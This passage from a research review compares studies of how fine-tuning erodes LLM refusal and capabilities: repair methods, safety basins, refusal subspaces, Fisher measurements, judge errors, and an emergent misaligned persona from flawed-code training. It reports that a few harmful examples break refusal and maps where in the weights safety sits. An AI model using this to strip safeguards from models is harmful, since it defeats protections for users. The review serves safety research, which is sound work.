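| Llama, Winogrande | 88.0 / 75.5 / 84.0 | 68% | 79% |
| Llama, WikiQA | 87.5 / 84.5 / 87.5 | 100% | over 90% |
| Llama, MedQA | 87.5 / 79.0 / 84.0 | 59% | 106% |

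In the four derivatives that had lost refusal, DG-Hard restored 59% to 100% of it without safety data, which is useful for a developer who has only the parent and fine-tuned weights.

A derivative can lose capability without becoming more willing to help with harmful requests. The two Qwen derivatives that lost no refusal had both lost capability. The one trained on MedQA lost nearly all of its score on school mathematics, the worst collapse in the study, yet it refused slightly more harmful requests than its parent.

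Repairing that derivative made it refuse less than either the parent or the unrepaired model. Over-refusal was also lower than in both (1.2%, compared with 2.0% and 4.4%), and the severity of harm was higher than in both. Simple accounts of interpolation do not predict this, but DG-Hard does not stay on the line between parent and derivative, so its result need not fall between theirs. The result might also be chance, since the same unmodified Qwen parent scored 95.0%, 96.0% and 97.0% in the table's three rows, and a difference of 3.5 points is not much larger than that variation.

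For Llama trained on Winogrande, the repair recovered 68% of the refusal lost in fine-tuning but reversed only 51% of the rise in the severity score. Fine-tuning had raised that score from 0.048 to 0.140, and the repair lowered it to 0.093. The gap was smaller for the medical Llama, at 59% for refusal and 52% for severity. The two safety tests use different requests, judges and scales. Since their results can differ by 17 points for one repair of one model, a similar gap between mathematics and refusal would not be good evidence of separate causes.

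Fine-tuning reduced over-refusal in all three Llama derivatives, and DG-Hard partly reversed the drop. In the Winogrande case, over-refusal fell from 8.0% to 3.6% after fine-tuning, then rose to 5.6% after the repair. Fine-tuning seems to have made Llama less likely to refuse requests, whether harmful or not, and DG-Hard restored some of that tendency to refuse, including some mistaken refusals.

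### The argument for a single mechanism

Abro and Tahir conclude that one mechanism probably explains why old skills recover, the new skill survives and safe behaviour returns. In their account, noise in the fine-tuning update damages whatever the parent model had learned, so removing the noise repairs all of it.

The safety sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Only four derivatives lost refusal, each comes from a single training run, and one of them lost just 3 points. Average recovery in those four was roughly similar for refusal (79%) and capability (about 90%), but the medical Llama recovered the least refusal and the most capability. This mismatch is also weak evidence, because the model's capability figure comes from one benchmark that had dropped by 3.6 points.

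The safety table also has no results for interpolation, so we can't tell whether filtering out noise helped restore refusal, or whether just shortening the update might do as well. The filtered update for Qwen trained on Winogrande was 31% as long as the original. Under the quadratic account, interpolating to that length would undo 90% of the damage to any trait, and DG-Hard also restored 90% of refusal. For the medical Llama, whose filtered update was 19% as long, the same calculation predicts 96%, but DG-Hard restored 59%. These predictions are rough, and interpolating that far would also sacrifice much of the new skill, which DG-Hard mostly keeps.

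Even if DG-Hard recovered equal shares of the lost mathematics ability and refusal, this would not show that the same patterns had damaged both, because the method deletes thousands of patterns per matrix and different ones may have caused each loss.

A more direct test would add only the deleted part of the update, without the strong patterns, to the parent. If the resulting model lost both its mathematical ability and its tendency to refuse harmful requests, that would suggest the supposed noise harms both. Adding random noise of the same size to the parent would then show whether the damage comes from randomness or from something specific in the deleted part.

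Abro and Tahir did run one experiment that could help if someone repeated it for refusal. In Qwen trained on Winogrande, they filtered only some of the matrices. Accuracy on GSM8K had dropped from 93.0% to 57.1%. Filtering only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, brought it back to 89.2%. Filtering only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, left it at 58.5%. This suggests that the damage was in the feed-forward layers, but filtering the attention layers removed only 3% of the update's length, compared with 37% for the feed-forward layers, so the two repairs were far from equal in size. If refusal had come back when mathematics did not, or the reverse, that would have been better evidence about causes than any of the recovery shares. (Fisher measurements, which estimate how much a model's behaviour depends on each weight, address the same question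 of location.)

### Learning rates and written answers

Much of the forgetting that repairs undo may be avoidable. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use software tools with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 64 examples per step, and separately with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 16 examples per step.

| Model | Tool use | Average of six older abilities |
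|---|---|---|
| Parent | 41.2 | 65.0 |
| Higher learning rate | 67.4 | 54.3 |
| Lower learning rate | 66.3 | 63.5 |

With the gentler setting, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new skill and 9.27 points higher on the old abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. The gentler setting kept 96% of the other setting's gain and avoided 87% of its damage. Under the quadratic account, an interpolated model that kept 96% of the gain would undo only about 36% of the damage. This comparison favours gentler training, but the researchers changed the learning rate and batch size together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

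The six older abilities did not include mathematics or refusal, but the researchers also repeated an experiment that covered both. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and measured its average score on five other tests (one of instruction-following, two of mathematics and two of safety). The average fell by 33.0 points at the higher learning rate and rose by 0.6 points at the lower one, where the model also learned more of the new task. Lowering the learning rate can apparently protect a mixture of capability and safety, although the average could hide differences between the two.

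In their main experiments, Joshi and colleagues measured nine abilities separately and found that most of the damage was to answers the model had to write itself. At the highest learning rate, scores on written answers fell by 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and training method, while scores on fixed-choice tests fell by 3 to 8 points. The written tests covered instruction-following, code, mathematics, refusal of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks.

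Solving mathematics problems step by step and refusing requests, the two abilities lost, both require the model to write a response. A fixed-choice test measures only which of several given answers the model rates most likely. Fine-tuning may change what a model tends to write while leaving much of what it knows in place. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing this by giving the same questions in both fixed-choice and written-response form.

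However, their results for a legal task suggest that the written abilities are not all lost in the same way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the American bar exam, once with ordinary fine-tuning and once with self-distillation. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answers, and a copy of it that can see the correct solution guides each step. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of new and old scores.

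| Test | Parent | Ordinary | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam (new task) | 49.7 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| Mathematics | 72.3 | 52.9 | 70.0 |
| Code | 60.1 | 45.4 | 55.1 |
| Instruction-following | 73.3 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 77.2 | 65.2 | 70.9 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 21.5 | 10.7 | 11.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8 | 71.6 | 71.7 |

Self-distillation avoided 88% of the loss in mathematics, 48% of the loss in refusal and 10% of the loss in resistance to jailbreaks, but none of the loss in instruction-following. The order was similar in a 14-billion-weight version of the model, with 80% avoided for mathematics, 21% for refusal and 9% for resistance to jailbreaks. If all these losses had the same cause, a method that prevented nearly all of the loss in mathematics should have prevented more of the others. This is some of the better evidence that the losses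 have separate causes, because each comparison uses the same parent and new task. The learning rates differed slightly, but at 14 billion weights the self-distilled model had the higher rate and still lost much less ability in mathematics.

Joshi and colleagues also found that most of the abilities rose and fell together across their training settings. The pattern was strong enough that choosing settings with only three tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal) led to the same choices as using all nine.

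This correlation is weaker evidence for a common cause than it seems. A higher learning rate makes training harsher in every respect, so even unrelated kinds of damage would increase together. The damage apparently depends on more than the distance from the parent, though, because none of several measures of how far the weights had moved clearly distinguished the models that forgot a great deal from those that did not. The direction of the update must matter as well as its length, which fits the curvature term in the quadratic account.

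### Which abilities change most

Joshi and colleagues mostly varied the training of one model family. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) also varied the models and the data. They fine-tuned seven instruction-trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical material. They used instruction fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and DPO (direct preference optimization), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

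CapTrack sorts abilities into three groups: what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. The default behaviours include refusal of unsafe requests and the length and layout of answers. CapTrack reports results as percentage changes from the parent model's score. The table shows some of the changes after instruction fine-tuning on legal material, averaged over the models in each family.

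| Ability or behaviour | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of formatting | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |
| Coverage of the key points | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Following instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |

Default behaviours changed the most. Among the skills, knowledge of other languages fell the most, by up to 29.4% for Llama. The parametric knowledge category, which also includes mathematics and code, fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma. Ordinary benchmarks can miss such changes. One 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data scored slightly higher than its parent on a knowledge test and on instruction-following, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

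Thede and colleagues found that fine-tuning affected two kinds of refusal differently. After DPO, refusals of unsafe requests fell by 1.1% for Qwen and 7.1% for Llama. After instruction fine-tuning, the models more often declined harmless tasks in which the final question of a long text had been cut off. The rate at which they attempted these tasks fell by 17.5% for Llama and 54.9% for Gemma. A developer who measured only one of these behaviours might conclude that fine-tuning makes models too compliant, or that it makes them too cautious.

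Some of these changes may not be losses. Shorter answers suit some users, and declining a task that contains no question is reasonable. Thede and colleagues point out that many models whose default behaviour had changed a lot still performed well when prompted appropriately, so a model that has stopped refusing may still be able to recognise a harmful request.

The different abilities changed largely independently of one another. Thede and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of abilities across models, subjects and training methods. The median strength was only 0.21, and 5% of the pairs had a high correlation. This is compatible with the strong correlations that Joshi and colleagues found, because harsher training damages most abilities together when the parent and the data stay the same, while changing either one changes which abilities suffer. A single cause for all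 forgetting would explain the shared damage but would not easily explain why the affected abilities vary.

Thede and colleagues also tried moving derivatives back toward their parents. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on legal material, they compared linear interpolation with several methods that drop part of the update. Every method reduced both the average drift and the gain on legal tasks. This result is less favourable than that of Farn and colleagues, whose merged models usually kept the whole task gain. Because the curves average drift over all abilities, they cannot show whether refusal returns sooner or later than mathematical ability.

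### Judges that mistake nonsense for harm

Comparing capability and safety requires a safety score that actually measures safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found cases where the score did not, in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on harmless data. Two of the datasets require very short answers, a single letter for ARC and "True" or "False" for BoolQ.

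Some of the resulting models gave the same kind of answer to every prompt. When asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder, one replied "FALSE". Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked this answer as unsafe, although it contained no help with destroying evidence.

The next table shows the effect for the models trained on ARC. It gives harmful answers as the percentage of the 1,840 unsafe requests for which Llama Guard flagged the model's answer. The SafeLoRA column uses the settings that produced the fewest flagged answers.

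| Model | Accuracy on ARC: parent / derivative | Harmful answers: parent / derivative / SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.3 / 68.6 | 9.4 / 10.7 / 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.4 / 85.6 | 5.1 / 6.5 / 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.2 / 86.9 | 27.0 / 48.7 / 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4 / 91.0 | 6.8 / 35.8 / 18.3 |

Both Qwen models improved on science questions while their safety scores fell sharply. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the answers of one such Qwen3-4B model and found that most were incoherent single characters. Llama Guard had classified many of these as unsafe, so the model's lost ability to write a sensible reply was counted as a loss of safety.

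If a judge marks incoherent answers as unsafe, a loss of capability also counts as a loss of safety, and a repair can appear to restore both. Suppose a parent model gives harmful answers to 5 of 100 requests. After fine-tuning, it answers 40 of them with a single letter and gives harmful answers to 3 of the other 60, the same rate as before. If the judge also marks 30 of the single-letter answers as unsafe, the measured harmful rate rises from 5% to 33%. A repair that restores ordinary sentences brings it back to 5%, even though fine-tuning never made the model more likely to give harmful answers. SafeLoRA reduced both incoherence and the harmful rate in these experiments, so part of its apparent effect on safety could come from this error.

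Measured safety depends on the judge and benchmark, even when the model's answers make sense. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general instructions, the share of answers Llama Guard rated harmful fell between the first and last rounds of training, but compliance rose according to a different judge, which scores only whether the model complied. Llama-3.1-8B trained on school mathematics was safer than its parent on one set of requests and less safe on another.

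Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the training data and then declined, while accuracy on the new task kept improving. If later training can restore some safety, a fine-tuned model further from its parent is not always less safe.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity along with safety. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is under another language model, and it is usually high for nonsense. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the new task, so that a model trained to choose between options is given a harmful choice rather than an open request.

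Abro and Tahir's over-refusal test provides such a check. Their judge counted any answer to a harmless question as over-refusal unless the model fully complied, so a model that replied with single letters would have scored close to 100%. The Qwen derivative trained on MedQA scored 4.4%, so it could still answer ordinary questions. It also refused 99.5% of the harmful ones, even though its score on school mathematics had fallen to 1.1%. In this case, the loss of capability without a loss of refusal does not look like a judge's mistake.

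## Measurements inside the weights: where each kind of trait is lost

A benchmark can show that a fine-tuned model lost arithmetic ability and kept refusal, but not where in the weights the damage happened. Several groups have examined the weights to find out. Some conclude that refusal depends on a small, fragile part of the model, and others that it is inseparable from everything else the model has learned. Both could be right, because a small part of a model can serve several purposes.

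### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues tested how much random change an aligned model can take before it stops refusing. They drew a random number for every weight and scaled these numbers so that, in each layer, the random change d was as long as the layer's own weights. Then they added a share s of it:

θ(s) = θ_aligned + s·d

At s = 0.1, every layer moves by a tenth of its own length. The researchers varied s between −0.5 and 0.5 and sent each altered model 80 harmful requests.

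Four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) each kept refusing for some distance in every direction tried, then stopped almost completely within a short further step. Peng and colleagues named the flat region the safety basin. It was wider for the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 than for the 7-billion one. It also depended on the prompt. They measured this with a score that roughly averages refusal over the whole range of s. For one version of Mistral, the score fell from 74 to 21 when they removed the system prompt.

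A gradual change inside the model can produce this sharp edge. If most requests start with similar margins, their refusals disappear at about the same point, as in the threshold example from the theory section. The requests tested here may have had similar margins because they were all openly harmful.

Unlike safety, capability changed gradually along one random direction from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Scores on algebra, American history and foreign policy questions showed no flat region and no edge, and the foreign policy score was slightly higher at s = 0.15 than at the original weights. Peng and colleagues conclude that the basin shape is unique to safety, but one model, one direction and three exam subjects are limited evidence for that. Exam questions probably vary more in difficulty than blunt harmful requests do, and that alone would give a smoother curve.

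In their sample answers, the model at s = −0.25 correctly added up a start-up's spending in a word problem, but also began to write a tutorial on computer viruses. At s = 0.25, it refused the virus request but said the word problem lacked information. These are only two prompts, but they show that a random change can remove either the ability to solve the problem or the refusal and leave the other.

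### A narrower basin in some directions

Random changes to the weights are a mild test. In a model with billions of weights, a random change puts only about a billionth of its squared length along any one direction. If refusal depends on a few directions, random changes barely move the weights along them, but fine-tuning may move them further. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised Llama-2's attack success rate to 85%.

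In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the weights of three models could move in two directions before refusal failed. The alignment direction runs from the unaligned model's weights to the aligned model's. The harmful direction is the one in which training on harmful data moves the weights. They measured distance relative to the size of the weights.

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
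|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The model tolerates only a short update along the harmful direction, so interpolation may have to undo most of the fine-tuning to restore refusal. If the update is four times as long as the model can tolerate, refusal returns only when α drops below 0.25, and much of the new skill may be gone by then.

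Yang and colleagues used this finding to build a training method, also called AsFT, that penalises any part of the update perpendicular to the alignment direction. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on school mathematics with some harmful examples mixed in, the method cut harmful answers from 56.0% to 14.4%, while accuracy rose from 23.8% to 26.0%.

AsFT did much worse in an independent test. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics and got 41.2% accuracy with ordinary training but 19.7% with AsFT. Djuhera and colleagues measured 22.7% for the parent, so the AsFT model had probably learned almost nothing. On Qwen2.5-7B, AsFT did not reduce accuracy, but it did not improve safety either.

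The likely reason is that almost every direction is at right angles to the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues report that the alignment direction has an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 with harmful directions and 0.0085 with random ones. Both are practically zero, though they take the smaller number as a sign that alignment encodes safety. If we treat an update as one long list of numbers, nearly all of it falls in the region that AsFT penalises, whether it is harmful or useful. The penalty may therefore work mostly by keeping the model close to its parent.

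### Looking for a safety subspace

SafeLoRA and AsFT both assume that the weight difference between an aligned and an unaligned model marks where safety is. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. A subspace is a set of directions together with all their combinations. The main test had four steps:

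1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the aligned weights, and find the k strongest patterns in each matrix of the difference by singular value decomposition. Their output directions form the columns of a matrix U.
2. Fine-tune the aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems, and separately on 4,000 harmful answers.
3. Keep only the part of each update that lies in the alignment directions, UUᵀΔ.
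4. Add this part to the aligned model, then measure its accuracy in mathematics and the harmfulness of its answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

For comparison, Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the test with randomly chosen patterns from the same weight difference and with patterns from a matrix of random numbers.

The harmful update and the mathematics update each had about the same share of their squared length in the alignment directions as in random directions. Directions specific to safety should hold more of the harmful update than of the mathematics update, and these did not. However, the part in the alignment directions had a stronger effect than an equally large random part. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of each full update's effect survived when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions. The random column uses the matrix of random numbers.

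| Model | Mathematics gain: alignment / random | Added harmfulness: alignment / random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% / 21% | 46% / 19% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% / 17% | 39% / 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% / 18% | 35% / 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% / 14% | 32% / 12% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% / 30% | 36% / 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions are just the directions in which any update has a large effect, which would mean that safety is entangled with general learning.

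The two smallest models fit that conclusion, since the alignment directions roughly doubled both effects. In the three larger models, the directions strengthened harmfulness more than mathematics. Rounding may explain some of this difference, because Qwen2.5 7B gained only 7 points in mathematics and the published scores are whole points. But the directions could also affect all traits, and safety the most.

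In a second test, closer to repair, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the alignment directions from the update. This reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but it reduced mathematical ability faster, so it had no advantage over random removal.

Perhaps some other set of directions holds safety. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates:

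overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖²/min(k₁, k₂)

The columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the main directions of the two updates, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of columns. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 if the span of one contains the other. For random directions, the overlap is on average the larger k divided by the number of dimensions. For example, two planes in a ten-dimensional space that share one direction and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5, compared with 0.2 by chance.

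Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. In the aligned models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. If a safety subspace existed, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, since both change safety. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same model and used the same training recipe, which might explain their overlap. But that doesn't explain the result in the models that the researchers made safe themselves by training pretrained models on harmless answers. In those models, the mathematics and safety updates overlapped most, even though they had different starting points.

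The measure doesn't distinguish between the same and opposite directions, so an update and its exact reverse have an overlap of 1 even though one undoes the other.

The last test compared the models' internal activity on mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. The main directions again overlapped, and the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with mathematics. This test could easily miss a real difference. Suppose harmful prompts produce the internal states (x, 1) and harmless ones produce (x, −1), with x anywhere from −100 to 100. The main direction is the same for both, so they overlap almost completely, but the second number separates them perfectly.

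Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusal in a given model, but they argue against the stronger claim that a stable subspace holds safety and nothing else. Their tests cover only linear directions, so a nonlinear boundary might still separate safety from other behavior. They produced their harmful updates by training on harmful answers, which may not damage the same directions as fine-tuning on harmless data that accidentally weakens refusal.

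### Other coordinates

The weight difference between aligned and pretrained models may be a poor guide to where refusal is located. Kim and colleagues looked instead at the model's activity while it processed pairs of harmful requests and refusals from a safety dataset.

Suppose refusal depends only on the sum of two weights, w₁ + w₂. Freezing w₁ during fine-tuning doesn't protect refusal, because changing w₂ still changes the sum. But we can also describe the two weights by their sum and their difference. Fine-tuning can then keep the sum fixed, which fully protects refusal, and change only the difference to learn the task.

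Kim and colleagues do this for whole layers. They find the strongest patterns in each layer's input on safety data, rewrite the weights in terms of those patterns, and freeze the coefficients to which refusal is most sensitive. After ordinary fine-tuning, a Llama-2 model they had trained for safety had an average attack success rate of 53.8% across four kinds of attack. Freezing half of the original weights reduced this to 18.4%, and freezing a tenth of the rewritten weights instead reduced it to 14.7%.

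The advantage was smaller on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Freezing the important weights as they were reduced attack success from 20.8% to 9.2%. Rewriting them in different coordinates before freezing reduced it to 6.9%, with mathematics accuracy 1.4 points lower. The right coordinates therefore help protect refusal, but the small loss in mathematics suggests the frozen directions were useful for more than safety.

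### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how strongly a model's answers depend on small changes to its weights. If a tiny step in some direction greatly changes the probability of an answer, the Fisher information in that direction is high. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, estimated it as

F = average of ggᵀ

Here g lists how fast the log-probability of a chosen answer changes with each weight. In a model with two weights, one example might give g = (3, 0) and another g = (0, 1). The matrix F then has a value of 4.5 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, so the first accounts for 90% of the total. F is closely related to H, the curvature matrix in the quadratic account.

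The chosen answers for safety were refusals of 100 harmful prompts, and those for capability were correct answers to 100 questions from SciQ, a science test. Using the same baseline model for both, Guo and colleagues calculated the top direction's share of the 64 largest values in each matrix. The share was 0.491 for safety and 0.271 for science. The gap was wider in the second-to-last layer, where the shares were 0.718 and 0.223. Refusal therefore seemed to depend on fewer directions than science knowledge did.

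They then fine-tuned aligned models on 100 harmless instructions. In the last layer's feed-forward output matrix, the top value for refusal rose to 11.2 times its earlier level, while the top value for science rose to only 1.2 times. In the middle layers, the values for refusal continued to fall. Guo and colleagues infer that the model still detects harmful requests but that its last layers no longer turn this detection into a refusal, which they call a routing failure.

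The contrast between safety and capability is less secure than these figures suggest. Capability here was measured with only one science test. Elsewhere in the same study, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly a third of its lead over guessing, and the Fisher measurements don't cover that loss.

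The two increases are also measured from different starting models, the one for refusal from a model trained on 10,000 refusals and the one for science from a model trained on science questions. The starting model matters because g is small when a model is already almost certain of the chosen answer. In a simple choice between refusing and complying, g is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, g² grows 2,500 times. Some of the 11.2-fold increase may therefore be a result of lost refusal rather than its cause. Lost refusal can't explain the whole increase, because the values in the middle layers would then have risen too.

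The concentration figures avoid this problem because they come from one shared model, but similar wording among the answers may explain them. Refusals tend to begin with nearly the same words, while answers to science questions vary. Identical answers tend to produce similar g's, which put most of the total into one direction whatever the trait. A fair control would pair harmless prompts with one stock reply, or harmful prompts with refusals in many different wordings. If the stock reply also gave a share near 0.49, the figure would reflect repetition rather than safety.

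### Patching the last layer

Guo and colleagues also converted the model's internal state after each layer into scores for possible next words on harmful prompts. They compared the scores of words that typically start a refusal with those of words that typically start a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal words' scores still rose through the later layers, but the compliant words' scores rose more.

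They then used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one model into another during a run. Copying the aligned model's state after the last layer into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the lost margin between refusal and compliance. This is weak evidence that the last layer did the damage, because only a final rescaling and the conversion into word scores come after that layer, so the patch practically gives the fine-tuned model the aligned model's first word. The patch would work almost equally well if the damage had begun in the first layer.

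The patches at earlier layers are more useful because their effect grew with depth, which means that the later layers of the fine-tuned model could still turn a healthy state into compliance. This suggests that at least some of the damage is in the later layers. In the medical Llama-2 repaired with SPECTRA, however, the refusal signal was already weak when it reached the layer under repair, so the location of the damage may differ between models.

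### How quickly each trait goes and returns

The study's ordinary test scores may be better evidence than its Fisher values. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then MMLU accuracy, both in percent, after fine-tuning on harmless instructions.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | 6.2 / 68.6 | 7.3 / 74.3 |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4 / 55.0 | 63.6 / 69.7 |
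| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2 / 28.0 | 57.9 / 50.6 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4 / 68.2 | 4.5 / 74.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8 / 65.3 | 9.1 / 71.7 |

When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, refusal collapsed within the first 100 examples and got no worse after that. General knowledge kept falling, in Llama almost to the level of guessing. With LoRA, Llama lost much of its refusal and little of its knowledge. A single kind of damage that grew steadily with training would not easily produce both patterns. (The full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the harsher of the two rates that Joshi and colleagues compared on tool use, so gentler training might have avoided much of this.)

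Refusal also came back easily. Ten safety examples reduced attack success to zero in models fine-tuned on 100 harmless instructions, and 50 were enough for models fine-tuned on 5,000. The same 50 examples restored little knowledge. In a Llama model with extra safety training, MMLU accuracy had fallen from 66.5% to 30.6%, and the examples raised it only to 32.7%.

The safety examples taught refusal and nothing about exam questions, so the separation may be less clean than it looks. Fifty exam questions with answers might have restored much of the MMLU score, but nobody tried that. The researchers also report no test of over-refusal after the recovery, so we can't rule out that some of these models refused nearly everything.

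Guo and colleagues then restored refusal without changing the weights, by making each answer begin with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one safety-trained version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. They argue that a fixed phrase contains no knowledge of safety, so the model must still have had that knowledge. But a refusal is the natural continuation of an apology, even for a model that has only learned to predict text. Giving the same opening to a model with no safety training would show how much of the effect comes from the phrase alone.

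### Sensitive directions can be shared

A trait can depend on very few directions without having them to itself. Suppose the damage from an update with two parts, x and y, is

refusal: 5x² + 0.05y²
mathematics: x² + y²

About 99% of refusal's sensitivity is in the first direction, so refusal would appear highly concentrated in a Fisher measurement. But mathematics depends on the first direction too. For an update of (1, 1), removing the first component prevents 99% of the damage to refusal and half of the damage to mathematics. Removing it also discards anything useful that the model learned in that direction, much as Ponkshe and colleagues found when they filtered updates.

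The example also fits the safety basin. A model's weights can move in billions of directions, and a random change rarely moves them far along the few that matter most to refusal, so the basin looks wide. Fine-tuning that moves the weights along those few directions soon reaches the basin's edge.

Guo and colleagues measured how concentrated each trait's sensitivity is, but not whether refusal and science are most sensitive to the same directions. Comparing those directions would test the explanation directly and require only the matrices they had already estimated.

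Under the quadratic account, halving the update removes 75% of the damage to either trait, however sensitive it is. But in this example refusal starts with more than twice as much damage as the other trait, so the remaining quarter may still be enough to keep the model complying with requests it should refuse.

### A misaligned persona

Fine-tuning can damage kinds of safety other than refusal. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, studied emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that can follow training on narrow bad data. Earlier work had linked it to a "persona", a direction in the model's internal activity that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones.

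Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws led it to give misaligned answers to 3.4% of general questions when done with LoRA, and to 0.3% when all the weights were updated. The LoRA update also lay along the persona direction 3.68 times as strongly as a random update of the same size, compared with 1.43 times for the full update. With secure code, the ratios were 1.71 for LoRA and 1.45 for full fine-tuning, so only LoRA on the flawed code produced a much higher ratio.

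Drake and Eberstadt also compared the persona with a second direction, running from the pretrained model's activity to the instruction-trained model's. All four fine-tuned versions of the instruction-trained model moved back toward the pretrained model by similar amounts, with cosine similarities of −0.75 to −0.80, even when the code was secure. Only the version trained with LoRA on flawed code moved toward the persona. The two directions were almost at right angles. A model can move far back toward the pretrained model without taking on the misaligned persona, which is good evidence that safety is more than one trait. But the researchers did not test refusal in these models, and the second direction covers everything instruction training changed, including helpfulness and style.

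Full fine-tuning is not safer in general. A model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest patterns of that update, misalignment grew steadily as they kept more. A filter like DG-Hard, which deletes weak patterns, might therefore remove some of this harm but would probably leave part of it.

Steering a model's internal activity away from the persona during training can also increase misalignment. When the researchers did this to a 7-billion-parameter model while training it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%, apparently because training compensated for the steering. Steering of the same size in random directions caused no increase.

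The persona varies with the training data. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions produced by flawed code and by bad medical, financial and sports advice, after correcting for directions in which the model's activity always varies a lot. Similarities between directions from different datasets ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, while repeated training on the same flawed code gave 0.75 to 0.84. A correction made from one kind of misaligned model may therefore do little for another kind. All of these results come from the Qwen2.5 family.

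## Recovery that leaves the derivative's weights unchanged

Measurements of the weights show where fine-tuning changed a model, but not whether a missing ability is still present in it. A more direct test keeps the derivative's weights fixed and changes, for example, the prompt or the model's activations. If the ability returns, part of what it needs must have survived fine-tuning, unless the intervention itself supplied the ability.

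Restoring an ability without changing the weights shows that the derivative retained it only if the help didn't supply the answer. Suppose a derivative no longer produces the name of Peru's capital. If it outputs "Lima" after someone adds "answer in one word" to the question, it still had the fact. But the same output doesn't show this if the prompt now includes a list of capitals or a second model supplied the answer. Real cases often fall in between, so it helps to check how much information the help contains and whether it would also work on a model that never had the ability.

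Refusal is harder to test this way than knowledge. A model can't guess a stranger's birthday, so if it gives the right date without being given it, the date must be in its weights. Refusing takes much less information, just a few stock words and a rough way to tell which requests sound dangerous. The ten examples and the apologetic opening that Guo and colleagues used to restore refusal may supply this information by themselves.

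### Choosing the wrong task

A model can fail at a task because it no longer identifies the task correctly. Suppose the parent picks the right procedure for 90% of questions of some kind, that procedure gives the right answer 80% of the time, and other procedures never do. The parent's accuracy is then 72%. If fine-tuning makes the model pick the right procedure only 30% of the time, accuracy falls to 24%. Accuracy also falls to 24% if the model still picks the right procedure 90% of the time but the procedure works only 27% of the time, so a benchmark score alone doesn't show which kind of damage occurred.

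Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan put forward an early version of this idea in 2024, under the name of the task inference hypothesis. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested a related idea by changing a derivative's internal activity. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task inside the model. They computed it as follows:

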